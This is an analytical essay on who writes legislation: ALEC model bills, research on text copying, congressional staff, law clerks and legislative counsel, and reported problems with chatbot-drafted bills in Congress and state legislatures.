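Legislators introduced ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act in at least 32 states from 2012 on, and 12 states made it law. The bill requires people with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, to claim money from trusts set up to compensate victims before they sue companies whose products may have made them ill. The title might lead a reader to expect a rule that companies must disclose which products contain asbestos.

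That can take months or even a year, and many patients die within a year of diagnosis. Their families can still sue, but for far less money, so a clause about the order of two legal steps can greatly reduce what a company has to pay.

Jerry Sonnenberg, a Republican state senator, introduced the bill in Colorado in 2017 at the urging of a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits. He thought more transparency would help all consumers. At the hearing he said he had not written the bill, and he relied on "my experts" to explain it. One of them was Mark Behrens, a lawyer who co-chaired ALEC's civil justice task force and was a paid consultant to an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. Sonnenberg later said he had not known about the Chamber connection.

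Behrens testified that the bill only brought forward the date of the claim against the trust and put no new burden on patients. A legislator could accept this without realising how much timing matters to someone with a year to live. Sonnenberg needed help checking the draft and got it from people who wanted it to pass.

In the bill's defense, Behrens said it would stop companies from paying for harm they had not caused, and ALEC's Bill Meierling said supporters believed it did create more transparency. Presumably they meant transparency for the companies, which would learn about a patient's other claims, but few readers would guess that from the bill's title.

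Colorado rejected the bill in 2017 and 2018. A Democratic legislator had asked why it needed 26 pages of technical language that might confuse victims, and called it "a gift to defendants". One sceptical reader with a reason to look can do a lot to expose misleading framing, though the bill passed in a dozen other states.

### Time, staff and experience

Hertel-Fernandez argues that legislators use ALEC's bills when they lack the time and staff to develop their own, especially if they already favour business. He tested this with an internal ALEC list of 231 state laws from 1995 and a survey of legislators from the same year. He compared 49 states in one analysis and 1,236 legislators in ten states in another. The estimates below hold the other factors he measured constant.

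| Comparison | Estimated use of ALEC bills |
|---|---|
| States whose legislators spent the least time on policy, and the most | 14 laws and about 2 laws |
| The most conservative state government, and the most liberal | 8 laws and 3 laws |
| Legislators with no committee leadership posts, and with three or more | 17 per cent and 7 per cent of their bills |

These comparisons are between extremes, and the median state enacted only three ALEC bills. A more typical difference in how legislators spent their time, one standard deviation, is associated with nearly three more laws, which is still large.

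Hertel-Fernandez also concludes that a lack of resources matters most among conservatives. He estimates that ALEC bills make up 10 per cent of the total for the most conservative legislator with three or more leadership posts, and 35 per cent for one with none. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker, because in both analyses the coefficient for whether the effect differs by ideology is too small to distinguish from zero. Effects multiply in these models, so the gap can look wider among conservatives simply because they use more ALEC bills to begin with.

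The finding on experience is also unsettled. Jansa and Garrett (LSE, 2015) report that the political scientist Mary Kroeger found the opposite, that experienced and well-resourced legislators introduced more ALEC bills.

Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, looked at what whole legislatures did with a text. They collected nearly 400 bills that states had passed on 12 policies between 1982 and 2014, such as "stand your ground" laws on self-defence. They compared each bill with those of states that had acted earlier and kept the highest similarity score. The score, called cosine similarity, depends on how often each word appears. If word i appears Aᵢ times in one text and Bᵢ times in the other, the score is

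100 × ΣAᵢBᵢ / (√ΣAᵢ² × √ΣBᵢ²).

Suppose a clause contains "owner" twice, "fine" twice and "pay" once, not counting common words. An exact copy scores 100. If someone replaces "owner" with "proprietor" both times, the score falls to 100 × 5/(3 × 3), or about 56, though the clause means the same. A law can also score high despite a large change. Oklahoma's stand-your-ground law scored 88 against Florida's, yet it extended legal protection to people who use deadly force at work.

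Hansen and colleagues found that more professional legislatures, which have longer sessions, higher pay and more money for staff, copied less. Going from the least professional legislature, New Hampshire's, to the most professional, California's, lowers the expected score by about 21 points using one index of professionalism and 14 using another. The existence of a model bill raises the expected score by about nine points. Staff funding looked like the most important component of professionalism, but a second analysis with weaker statistical assumptions did not confirm this.

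Legislators did not check all the text they copied. In 2014 Missouri's governor, Jay Nixon, vetoed a bill because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error copied from an ALEC model. Copying may also make laws less effective. In Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022), Jansa said that states that copied more of their organ donation laws had about 12 per cent less success in registering donors, although having such a law at all mattered much more.

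Hansen and Jansa (2021), in *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures*, extended the research to 18 policies and found that low-resource legislatures reworked complex policies about as much as well-resourced ones did. This conflicts with the assumption that a reader makes the same number of checks on every draft. Legislators with little time may save it for the bills that seem to need it, so short, apparently simple drafts could get too little attention. However, the scores cannot show who made the changes, and a lobbyist may have made some of them.

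### Sponsored bills in California

California's legislature is the most professional in the country, but it still gets many of its bills from outside. An organisation or individual who writes a bill and finds a legislator to introduce it may be listed as its "sponsor" in the official bill analysis. The law does not require legislators to name the sponsor, but they usually do, even when the name is awkward. For example, the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds is listed as the sponsor of a bill from the 2001–02 session.

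Kroeger's *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022) used these analyses to study bills from 1993 to 2014. Outside sponsors were behind 40 per cent of the bills introduced and over 60 per cent of those that became law, so a sponsored bill was more than twice as likely to pass as an unsponsored one. KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* found that 67 per cent of sponsored bills became law in the 2013–14 session, compared with 43 per cent of all bills.

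Kroeger then matched sponsored bills with unsponsored ones that were similar on several measured traits, and sponsorship was still linked with passage. She also found that legislators introduced fewer interest-group bills as they gained experience, which fits Hertel-Fernandez's results better than her earlier finding on ALEC does.

Outside groups sponsor a far larger share of bills in California than the 1 per cent that the 2019 search flagged nationwide. The two figures measure different things, since a sponsored bill need not copy a model from a public list. But the difference suggests that matching bills with known models misses much of the drafting that outsiders do, and that a legislature with professional staff can still rely on outside drafters.

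### Influence or agreement

A conservative legislator who introduces ALEC's tax bill may have wanted exactly that bill and copied it to save a week's work. In that case, ALEC did the drafting but changed little about what the legislator proposed. In *Text as Policy*, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) examined 500,000 state bills and found that sponsors with similar ideologies share a lot of text. This would be expected if legislators pick texts they already agree with, but also if groups approach only legislators likely to agree. The text alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

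Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that his figures cannot show what legislators would have enacted with more staff or less sympathy for business. He would need a case where their resources changed for reasons unrelated to their politics. Comparing legislators within the same state does rule out some other explanations, such as ALEC's focus on certain states. But a newcomer differs from a committee chair in more than staff, and may copy a bill because he needs to build a record quickly.

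Hansen and colleagues separate a state's decision to adopt a policy from its decision about how much text to copy, so their result is not just due to some states favouring certain policies. They cannot tell whether a state copied a model bill directly or copied another state that had done so. Kroeger's matching rules out explanations based on the traits she measured, but interest groups probably also favour popular ideas and legislators who are good at passing bills, and popularity and legislative skill are hard to measure.

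Individual cases come closer to showing what would have happened without the draft. Thomas Murt, a Republican in Pennsylvania's House, had put his name to 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator in the 2019 investigation. He was the main sponsor of only one, and for the rest he had relied on short memos from colleagues that neither included the bill's text nor named its author. After reporters showed him the list, he said he would reconsider his support for two, including one that shielded the company Crown Cork & Seal from asbestos claims. If his answer is reliable, he agreed with most of the bills he had signed without reading.

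Patrick Hope, who co-chaired the progressive caucus in Virginia's legislature, said some of his own colleagues had introduced ALEC bills because the bills seemed merely pro-business and nobody had told them how workers might be affected. Prior agreement therefore does not explain those bills well.

A legislator can also agree with a bill that he would never have thought of. Joe Haveman introduced Michigan's version of the Crown Cork & Seal bill after a lobbyist approached him. He agreed with the draft when he saw it and considered it a matter of fairness, but he told reporters, "Somebody targeted me, and I had to do it." The lobbyist put the company's problem on Michigan's agenda without needing to change Haveman's mind.

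Hertel-Fernandez's theory also builds on the idea that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already share their aims. He argues that ALEC makes pro-business bills easier to pass than other bills. Suppose a legislator would like to pass ten bills and has time for four. If ALEC has already written three of the ten, she will probably start with those, and some of the others will never get written. ALEC has then influenced which bills she introduces, even though she believes in all of them. Showing that legislators already agreed with their bills therefore limits the claim that groups persuade them, but doesn't undermine much of the claim that groups influence their agenda.

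### What changes when the drafter is a chatbot

A chatbot gives a legislator without staff some of what ALEC provides, including a subject for a bill, its full text and arguments for it. If Hertel-Fernandez is right, the legislators with the least time will rely on chatbots most. But a chatbot makes almost any kind of bill easier to produce, whereas ALEC does this for only one kind. A tenants' group with no lawyers can now produce a bill that looks as finished as a landlords' association's, which could weaken the advantage of groups that can afford to write model bills.

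As well as writing bills, interest groups get to know legislators. Hertel-Fernandez told the 2019 investigation that ALEC approaches legislators when they are first elected and builds lasting relationships with them. A chatbot can't spend years getting to know a committee chair, though it can write testimony. Vanel's lease bill had no organised group pressing for it and never left committee. AI may therefore increase the number of bills that legislators introduce more than the number they pass.

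Knowing who wrote a bill helps readers check it. If they learn that companies facing asbestos claims were behind a bill, for example, they can look closely at its clauses on lawsuits. A chatbot's draft has no declared sponsor, and its unrequested provisions may favour anybody or nobody. The Center for Public Integrity reported on a proposal to make legislators note where a model bill came from. For an AI draft, readers would learn much more from the prompt than from the chatbot's name, because they could see which choices the legislator asked for.

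A chatbot's text is also harder to trace. The 2019 search needed a model bill to compare with each bill, but a chatbot writes a new text each time. It might give two cities the same 30-day deadline in sentences that share no string of six words. Another of the investigation's tools searched about 60,000 bills for common language to find unknown model bills, according to the Online News Association's *Copy Paste Legislate*. That method could find phrases that a chatbot repeats, but not the same policy choice in different words. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's search for shared concepts might work better, though a shared concept is weaker evidence of a common source than shared wording.

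An interest group could exploit this by having a language model reword its own bill for each state. Before language models, a group that wanted 50 different versions had to pay lawyers to write them. Rewording could lower the similarity score without changing the legal effect, as replacing "owner" with "proprietor" did. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)* aligns texts word by word and subtracts points for mismatches, so it can still match texts after small edits, but a thorough rewrite would leave little to align.

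Model bills could also reach legislators through a chatbot without any group's involvement. ALEC publishes its model bills on its website, and the laws that states copied from them are public. A language model trained on these texts might reproduce ALEC's rule about trusts when a legislator asks for a bill on asbestos lawsuits. The legislator would see a provision common in American state law, with no sign that companies facing such lawsuits had helped spread it.

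## Staff who write for legislators and judges

Even legislators who take no bills from outside groups rarely write their own. For *The Politics of Legislative Drafting* (2002), Nourse and Schacter interviewed people who drafted bills for the US Senate Judiciary Committee. They found that staffers, lobbyists and professional drafters wrote the laws, not the senators, and that the process varied a great deal from bill to bill. They also found that legislators cared more about acting and reaching agreement than about the clarity that judges look for in a text. *The Origins of Legislation* (Sitaraman, 2015) relates the choice of drafting process to the bill's purpose, legislative politics and the need for sound policy.

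### From a member's idea to statutory text

*Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Gluck and Bressman, 2013) gives the fullest account of who does what in Congress. Over five months in 2011 and 2012, Gluck and Bressman asked 137 congressional staff, most of them lawyers, the same 171 questions. The staff came from both parties and both chambers, and worked for 26 committees or for the Offices of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn legislators' requests into statutory text.

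Members of Congress took part in drafting only "at a high level of generality". Committee staff and members' aides worked out the policy, sometimes as little more than bullet points, and legislative counsel then wrote much of the text. If Congress regulated food trucks, a member might decide that they should leave crowded streets, an aide might decide that they need permits, and a lawyer the member has never met might decide what counts as a food truck.

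Many members don't read the text of bills. "Members don't read text. Most committee staff don't read text," one respondent said, adding that everyone else works from summaries. In some committees, including Senate Finance and House Budget, members vote on a plain-language description of the bill and never on the statutory text. The full chamber votes on the text, but members often defer to the committee. The summary's author may therefore influence the vote more than the bill's drafter.

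Members do get involved in the wording when they disagree about it. A quarter of the respondents cited markups, the meetings where a committee debates and amends a bill, as an important stage. One said markups are "where representatives actually negotiate the details", and another said that hardly any bill passes without amendment. So a first draft in Congress gets more scrutiny than ChatGPT's draft did in Porto Alegre, at least in the clauses that someone disputes.

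Other choices reflect the needs of the institution. The second article on the survey, Bressman's *Statutory interpretation from the inside*, reports that staff sometimes write statutes in contorted ways to protect their committee's jurisdiction, and that the official estimate of a bill's cost greatly affects its language. A member reading such a clause would struggle to guess why it was written that way.

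Legislative counsel try to stay out of policy. The Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel describes itself as strictly nonpartisan and says it "refrains from formulating policy". In *Requesting Assistance*, it asks for as clear and complete a statement of the problem and the policy as possible. No statement covers everything, so someone has to choose a definition or a deadline when the request doesn't give one.

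A weakness of the survey is that the staff were describing their own importance. Gluck and Bressman acknowledge that committee staff might overrate the explanatory reports they write. But respondents said more than 60 times that counsel in another office write most of the statutory text, which staff who wanted to look important would be unlikely to volunteer.

### Aides who change offices

An aide can write every word of a bill without influencing the policy in it. Suppose a senator adopts an aide's draft with a low permit fee. The aide may have talked her out of a high fee, or put in a low one without her noticing. She may have hired the aide because they both dislike fees. Or the aide may favour high fees but have written a low one after learning that she prefers it. The text is the same in every case, but the aide has influenced the outcome only if the senator would otherwise have chosen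 a different fee.

The political scientist John Kingdon noticed that the votes of members of Congress matched their staff's positions strikingly well. At first he attributed this mostly to hiring, since members choose aides who agree with them and aides look for members they agree with. Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) report in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* that he later conceded staff might have more influence than he had thought.

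Montgomery and Nyhan tried to separate influence from hiring by following aides who moved between offices. If aides influence the members they work for, two members who have employed the same aide should behave more alike than their other characteristics would predict. The analysis covers seven Congresses between 1997 and 2011, and links two House offices if the same person worked for both in the current Congress or the previous two. In simplified form, the model is

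member's score = ρ × (average score of linked members) + other factors.

The score measures either a member's effectiveness at getting bills passed or their ideology as shown by their votes. The other factors include seniority and committee posts when the score measures effectiveness, and party and the district's presidential vote when it measures ideology. If ρ is above zero, members who have shared an aide are more alike than those factors predict. The table gives the combined estimates for the seven Congresses, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. The last two rows are placebo tests, and the bottom one covers only five Congresses because it needs data on moves in the two Congresses that follow.

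| Staff who link the offices | ρ for effectiveness | ρ for voting |
|---|---|---|
| Senior staff | 0.043 (0.010 to 0.096) | −0.003 (−0.029 to 0.020) |
| Senior and policy staff | 0.013 (−0.015 to 0.037) | 0.028 (0.013 to 0.047) |
| Lower-level staff | −0.016 (−0.070 to 0.027) | 0.006 (−0.016 to 0.067) |
| Senior staff who had not yet moved | 0.027 (−0.033 to 0.071) | Not tested |

Senior staff seem to affect how well a member gets bills through, while the wider group that includes policy aides seems to affect how the member votes. Montgomery and Nyhan suggest this is because senior staff negotiate with other offices and policy aides deal with the hundreds of votes a member casts. That is plausible, but they did not clearly predict beforehand which group would matter for which outcome.

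The effects are small. Effectiveness scores average about 1, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. If the linked members' average were one point higher, a member's expected score would rise by only about 0.04. Montgomery and Nyhan illustrate the effect with a Congress in which a committee chair's position brought linked members a benefit of 0.44 points, but that Congress had the highest ρ of the seven, at 0.193. In two others, ρ was slightly negative.

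The placebo tests examine whether the results could arise because similar offices tend to hire from each other. They use links through junior staff with no policy role, who should have little effect on a member's record, and through aides who have not yet moved, who can't have affected the new office. If hiring explained the results, these links should predict similarity too. Neither type did so reliably. But the interval for future moves includes 0.043, the main estimate for effectiveness, so hiring could still explain some or all of that result. Montgomery and Nyhan advise caution about treating their results as entirely causal.

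If the effect is real, it is evidence that aides do more than carry out their current boss's wishes, because a perfectly obedient aide would bring no trace of the last boss's positions. But the effect, especially on effectiveness, could reflect aides' skills and contacts more than their opinions. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) cites McCrain's finding that offices with more total staff experience tend to have stronger legislative records, which also fits that explanation.

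The method provides little evidence about aides who stay with one member, and only 12 per cent of senior and policy staff held those jobs with two or more House members. The findings may not generalize to other legislatures either. In the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, legislators who shared personal staff did not consistently vote more alike, and in some analyses they voted less alike than expected.

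### Aides who misjudge the voters

Staff can also misunderstand the wishes they are trying to serve. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey of chiefs of staff and legislative directors, who usually turn information from voters and lobbyists into a recommendation for the member. The aides guessed what share of people in their district or state supported each of five policies, and the researchers compared these guesses with local estimates based on large public surveys.

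The aides guessed poorly. About 91 per cent underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 per cent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, while nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Aides whose member faced a close election did no better overall.

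The errors were larger among aides whose own opinions differed from their constituents', and among those with more contact with business and conservative groups. Two experiments within the survey suggest that such groups affect what aides think. In one, which kept individual answers hidden, about 45 per cent of aides had changed their mind about legislation after a group contributed to their member's campaign. In the other, aides were more likely to regard a letter as representative of their constituents if it came from a business than from ordinary constituents.

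Only 101 people from 91 offices replied, or 9.6 per cent of those invited, and Democrats were overrepresented. More importantly for drafting, the survey did not measure whether aides' mistakes changed any bill or vote. Earlier research found that state politicians also overestimate how conservative their constituents are, so a member of Congress without staff might make the same mistakes. The survey weakens the claim that staff faithfully pass on what the public wants, but it does not show how well they carry out the member's wishes, since an aide can misjudge voters while knowing exactly what the member wants.

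### Law clerks and legal briefs

US Supreme Court justices employ law clerks, usually young lawyers who serve for a year and often write first drafts of opinions. Clerks offer a better test of influence than congressional aides in one respect, because each justice gets a new group every year.

*Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019) estimated clerks' ideology from their political donations and compared it with how the justices voted. Justices choose clerks before the term they serve in, and the researchers used this timing to help separate the clerks' effect from changes in the justices' own views. They found a modest influence overall and a substantial one in cases that were high-profile, legally significant or close. An earlier version, *Do Law Clerks Influence Voting on the Supreme Court?* (2016), estimated that a justice would cast about 4 per cent more conservative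 votes with their most conservative clerks than with their most liberal ones.

*Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, which used the party affiliations of 532 former clerks, had found a larger effect, about a third as large as that of the justices' own ideology. It controlled for the justices' preferences, but conservative justices tend to hire conservative clerks, so any part of those preferences that its measure missed could look like an effect of the clerks. The later study is more convincing on this point because it uses hiring dates, though donations are a rough guide to what a clerk believes.

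Bonica and colleagues think that clerks persuade justices rather than decide for them. A justice who delegated to save time would presumably do so in minor cases, but the clerks' influence was greatest in important ones. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a little persuasion is most likely to change a vote when the justice is already undecided. The study also measured votes, which clerks have less chance to affect than wording. A clerk who doesn't change a justice's vote might still choose the reasoning that lower courts must follow.

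Researchers have compared the wording of opinions with that of briefs, the written arguments that each side submits. Pamela Corley used plagiarism software on opinions from 2002 to 2004 and found an overlap of about 10 per cent, according to ABA Journal's *Study Shows When Justices Use Parties' Words in Their Own Opinions*. Adam Feldman compared opinions from 1946 to 2014 with almost 10,000 briefs, looking for passages of at least six words that matched by 80 per cent or more, the New York Times reported. Justice Clarence Thomas had the highest overlap in the most recent decade. The political scientist Paul Collins thought this might be related to how little Thomas took part in oral argument.

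These percentages are poor measures of influence. According to Empirical SCOTUS (2016), most of the recent overlap consists of citations and quotations that both texts share, or facts already established in a lower court. A justice may quote the same statute as a brief without having learned anything from the brief. The percentages can also miss a brief's influence when a justice adopts its whole argument in new words. Briefs also differ from drafts by clerks or aides because the other side files one too, so a justice who reads both can see which points are in dispute.

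There is better evidence that people who work for a justice learn what that justice wants. *The Influence of Personalized Knowledge at the Supreme Court* examined 40 years of votes and found that a lawyer who had once clerked for a justice was 16 per cent more likely to win that justice's vote than an otherwise identical lawyer who had never clerked. Clerking for a different justice gave hardly any of this advantage, which suggests that it came from knowing the particular justice. A clerk can use that knowledge to write the opinion the justice would have written, and later to win the justice's vote for a client.

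### What limits human drafters

Staff therefore have some influence of their own, but several things limit how far they depart from what their boss wants. Only some of these would also limit an AI system.

#### Party and career

Fewer than 50 of the 12,938 senior and policy aides in Montgomery and Nyhan's data worked for House members of both parties. An aide usually shares the member's broad aims from the start, and will find it easier to get a good job later if the member succeeds. But belonging to the same party is an imperfect safeguard. Montgomery and Nyhan argue that staff have become more loyal to parties than to individual members, and many can hope for better-paid work at a lobbying firm.

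A language model has no career and no prospect of a lobbying job, although the company that trains it has commercial interests. The same model can write for a Republican and a Democrat on the same day. An official can tell it to follow a party's platform, which may work well where the platform covers the point, but few platforms cover details such as the definition of a food truck.

An AI system resembles legislative counsel more than a party aide in that it serves both parties. But counsel try to leave policy to whoever requested the draft, whereas ChatGPT added five provisions that Rosário had neither requested nor implied. A model could follow counsel's practice if instructed to leave such points blank.

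#### Dismissal

"Staff don't keep their jobs if they disagree with members," one of Gluck and Bressman's respondents said. The threat of dismissal gives aides a reason not to go against members' wishes, and actual dismissals remove those who do. Neither works unless someone notices, so an aide who hides a minor provision in a long bill may keep her job for years.

The threat of dismissal is also a weaker check on the people who write most of the text. Bressman describes legislative counsel as not directly accountable to members. Their main restraints are professional duty and their office's need to keep both parties' trust. In *About Us*, the Senate office dates its reputation for neutrality to 1919 and promises senators lawyer-client confidentiality for its work.

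An official who dislikes a model's drafts can switch to another model, much as she could replace an aide. But there is no good reason to think that the prospect of losing one office's business makes a model draft more carefully. It may make the developer more careful, particularly if many customers complain about the same fault. A senator can dismiss her aide the same afternoon, but one city council's objection to a 30-day deadline will have little effect on a product with a billion users.

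#### Answering questions

A member can ask an aide why a clause is there. If the aide says that a figure in it came from the transport department, the member can call the department. Rosário had no such source for his deadline, and Vanel could not explain how Auto-GPT had arrived at its subject.

Current AI systems can search for comparable laws, cite them and answer an official's questions for as long as the official likes. But if the official asks why a draft says 30 days, the model composes a new answer, which may not describe where the figure came from. People also invent reasons afterward, but an aide can often produce the memo or the colleague that supplied the figure. If a model looks up its sources before it writes and keeps a record of them, the official can likewise check those sources without relying on the model's explanation.

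It also matters whether the drafter asks questions. A lawyer who gets a one-line request for a food truck rule will probably call back to ask whether the rule should cover coffee carts. A model can also ask, and officials can instruct it to list every choice they left open. But ChatGPT gave Rosário a finished draft without asking him anything.

Conversation can increase a drafter's influence as well as limit it. If Bonica and colleagues are right that clerks persuade justices, discussing cases with them is probably one way clerks do it. An official who questions a model closely about a draft may find mistakes, or may be convinced by a fluent defense of them.

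#### Knowing the member

Members tend to give important tasks to long-serving aides who know what they want and can guess how they would answer a question nobody has time to ask. A general-purpose chatbot given a short prompt has little information about the member beyond what is public, so its answer is more likely to resemble what legislators in general would want.

This limit could apply to an AI system more easily than the other three. An office could give the system the member's votes, speeches, letters and past edits, and it could process more of that record in an hour than a new aide could in a month. It would not have what the member says in the corridor unless someone wrote it down. Before advising on gun sales or the minimum wage, it could consult the surveys behind the district estimates that Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues used, so its estimate of voters' opinions might be more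 accurate than the aides'. It would be up to the member whether a draft follows the voters or the member's own convictions.

### Junior staff also make errors

Defenders of AI drafting can reply that this comparison overstates the abilities of human staff. Many aides in members' personal offices are young and have no legal training, according to Bressman, and Gluck and Bressman's respondents worried about high turnover. Even the senior aides surveyed by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues badly misjudged their constituents, and their errors correlated with their own opinions. A language model may offer more information about asbestos trusts than an overworked 23-year-old aide, who may be no better able to explain a clause copied from a lobbyist.

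This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human drafting is reliable or neutral. A fair test would compare an AI draft with what the office would otherwise have produced, which may be a junior aide's rushed draft or no draft at all. The reply is less convincing about accountability, because it shows only that the limits on human drafters often fail, and some of those limits would be even weaker for AI.

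Seventeen of Gluck and Bressman's respondents volunteered that a staffer's identity, age or experience affected how people viewed the explanatory material he or she wrote. One contrasted something by a 23-year-old with a well-researched, 25-page report from the chair of an important subcommittee. A chatbot can help a 23-year-old produce 25 pages that look well researched, so colleagues may no longer be able to tell from the text how carefully they need to check it.

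In many offices, an aide and a model will draft together. The aide writes the prompt, reads the result and passes it on under her own name. The legislator she works for can still question her about the draft and dismiss her if it goes wrong, so she has a strong reason to check it. But she can't warn the legislator about a provision that the model added and she didn't notice.

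## Chatbot drafts in Congress and state legislatures

Before a member of the US House introduces a bill, an aide usually sends it to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel. By 2026, aides and outside groups were sending the office bills written by ChatGPT or Claude, according to an August report by Owen Dahlkamp for Politico. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report, which draws on interviews with eight current and former officials who had worked for or with the office. Four House staffers involved in drafting also told Dahlkamp that AI use was becoming routine.

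An anonymous person who had advised the office on the technology said its lawyers spend "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than they would need to write it from scratch. This is one person's estimate, but it's plausible because the lawyers have to find what is wrong with a draft, which may take longer when the text looks finished.

### The office's workload

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel was already busy. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025), given to a House subcommittee, reports that the office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments during the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024). Members introduced only 10,564 bills. The office had 68 attorneys in 2024, so each handled roughly 380 texts a year, or about three every two working days.

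The attorneys' average experience fell from 15.5 years in 2018 to 12.1 in April 2025, largely because the office hired more of them. It grew from 47 attorneys to 73, and their combined experience rose from about 730 years to about 880. But the lawyers who know an area of law best also have to train the newcomers, which Burke called a "training bottleneck". Stan reports that when Burke testified again in March 2026, the office had 78 attorneys, 58 per cent of whom had served less than ten years.

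None of these figures separates AI drafts from others, and the growth began before chatbots. Wade Ballou (2024), who headed the office before Burke, reported that it prepared 24,524 drafts in 2017 and 29,821 in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025, requests were 72 per cent higher than two years earlier, while the number of bills introduced rose by 39 per cent. Either easier drafting or an election that had just given one party the White House and both chambers could produce that pattern. Burke did not attribute the rise to AI.

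### Errors in the drafts

The reported errors include definitions that leave people out and wrong citations of existing statutes. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* gives the example of a draft that defines "state" as only the 50 states, which would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from a federal programme. Ballou told Politico that AI would also fail to recognise whether money should be provided as a tax credit, deduction, exclusion or grant.

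Suppose a member wants to give families $1,000 towards a heat pump. The table compares a family that owes $5,000 in income tax, and pays 22 per cent on its last dollars of income, with a family that owes no income tax.

| What the bill provides | Gain to the family that owes $5,000 | Gain to the family that owes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction: the family subtracts $1,000 from its taxable income | $220 | $0 |
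| Exclusion: the family pays no tax on $1,000 that an employer gives it for the heat pump | $220, besides the employer's money | $0, besides the employer's money |
| Ordinary credit: the family subtracts $1,000 from its tax bill | $1,000 | $0 |
| Grant: the government pays the family $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Each version could be valid law and have the same title. If a chatbot writes "deduction", the poorer family will get nothing, and a lawyer who checks the grammar and citations will find no error. The member's request left this choice open, so the drafter had to make it.

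Some of the reported errors should become rarer, because a model that looks up current law can check its own citations. But many offices may not have the best tools for this. Senate offices can use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not more advanced tools, according to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (McDaniel, 2026). The House has software called the Comparative Print Suite that shows how a bill would change existing law, and Engadget reports that it returns an error if it can't find where a change belongs. That would catch an amendment to a nonexistent paragraph but not the deduction, since the right choice there depends on whom the member wants to help.

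### Text before policy

For much of the postwar period, the House's main tax drafter was a lawyer named Ward Hussey. Once members and expert staff had agreed on a concept, Hussey would question the staff about their policy choices, the consequences and the alternatives. Only then would he and a colleague write any statutory language. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes this process, drawing partly on interviews with government tax lawyers that Shu-Yi Oei and Leigh Osofsky published in 2019. Hussey would presumably have asked whether families that owe no tax should get help paying for a heat pump.

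A lawyer who receives a finished chatbot draft has to infer the member's intent from the text. The word "deduction" might reflect the member's wishes, the aide's guess or the chatbot's default wording. A definition of "state" that omits the District of Columbia might be a mistake or the member's choice. The lawyer can call the aide, but the aide may not know either. According to Engadget, staff who use AI to draft a proposal no longer have to "learn the issue as deeply". If nobody can explain why a clause is there, it is easiest to correct its form and leave it in.

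Politico's sources support the claim that lawyers receive draft text instead of a policy request and work hard to fix it. They only suggest that the chatbot's choices remain in the bill afterward. The lawyers reportedly rewrite these bills, and a thorough rewrite could remove the choices along with the wording. Porto Alegre's human drafters reworded nearly all of ChatGPT's ordinance and kept most of its provisions, but that was a single short text. A good test would compare the chatbot's draft of many House bills with counsel's version and the bill as introduced, but the earlier drafts aren't public.

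Drafting the text first is also older than AI. The House's tax committee stopped debating concepts alone in the mid-1990s, when its chair, Bill Archer, began to require statutory language beforehand, and outside groups came to supply more of the proposals. Counsel could at least ask a lobbyist's lawyer what a clause was for. TaxProf Blog describes generative AI as possibly the endpoint of this long loss of expertise, but also suggests that staff could use it to recover some of what Hussey did, by going back and forth between policy and text. For example, an aide could ask a chatbot to list the ways of paying for heat pumps before asking it for a bill. This seems much better than asking for the bill straight away, though it takes more patience.

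Some text gets no legal review from counsel. By April 2025 the office had set up a "formatting only" track for clients who have proposed text and only want it laid out correctly. Burke said this saves his lawyers' time for clients who want their help, which is sensible given the workload. But an aide could submit a chatbot's heat pump bill for formatting only, and the member could then introduce it without any lawyer in the office having considered the deduction. Burke gave no figures for how often clients use the track.

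### House and Senate rules

The House and Senate both allow staff to use Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House also allows Claude, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and about half were in use by August 2026. One Republican aide said he used Copilot to write amendments to spending bills.

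In the summer of 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed an amendment to the annual defense bill with a summary that included a timestamp and the words "Claude responded:". One of her staffers had pasted in the chatbot's answer without cleaning it up. Luna pointed out that nothing prohibited this, and The Washington Post agreed that it broke no House rule. But many members read only summaries, so if a chatbot's summary leaves out a clause, a member can vote for that clause unknowingly, even if a person wrote the amendment.

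House guidance prohibits staff from using AI to finalize legislation. Most of the staff the Post interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody it asked could name a case in which either chamber had disciplined someone for breaking them. Better enforcement would help prevent garbled text and invented citations, but it would do less to limit agenda-setting power, because a person finalizing a heat pump bill can comply with the rule by reading and approving the whole draft, including the deduction.

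The South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026) reports that many state legislatures similarly allow AI as "a starting point for work" but not for a final product without human oversight. This rule makes sense if the worry is mainly about mistakes, but it lets AI make choices at the starting point, where a drafter has the most influence.

Individual offices can be stricter. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff must take AI training and may not use AI to generate final products such as floor speeches. Her office makes unannounced checks. She told the Post that she did not want "absolute schlock showing up in my memos".

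### Legislators without staff

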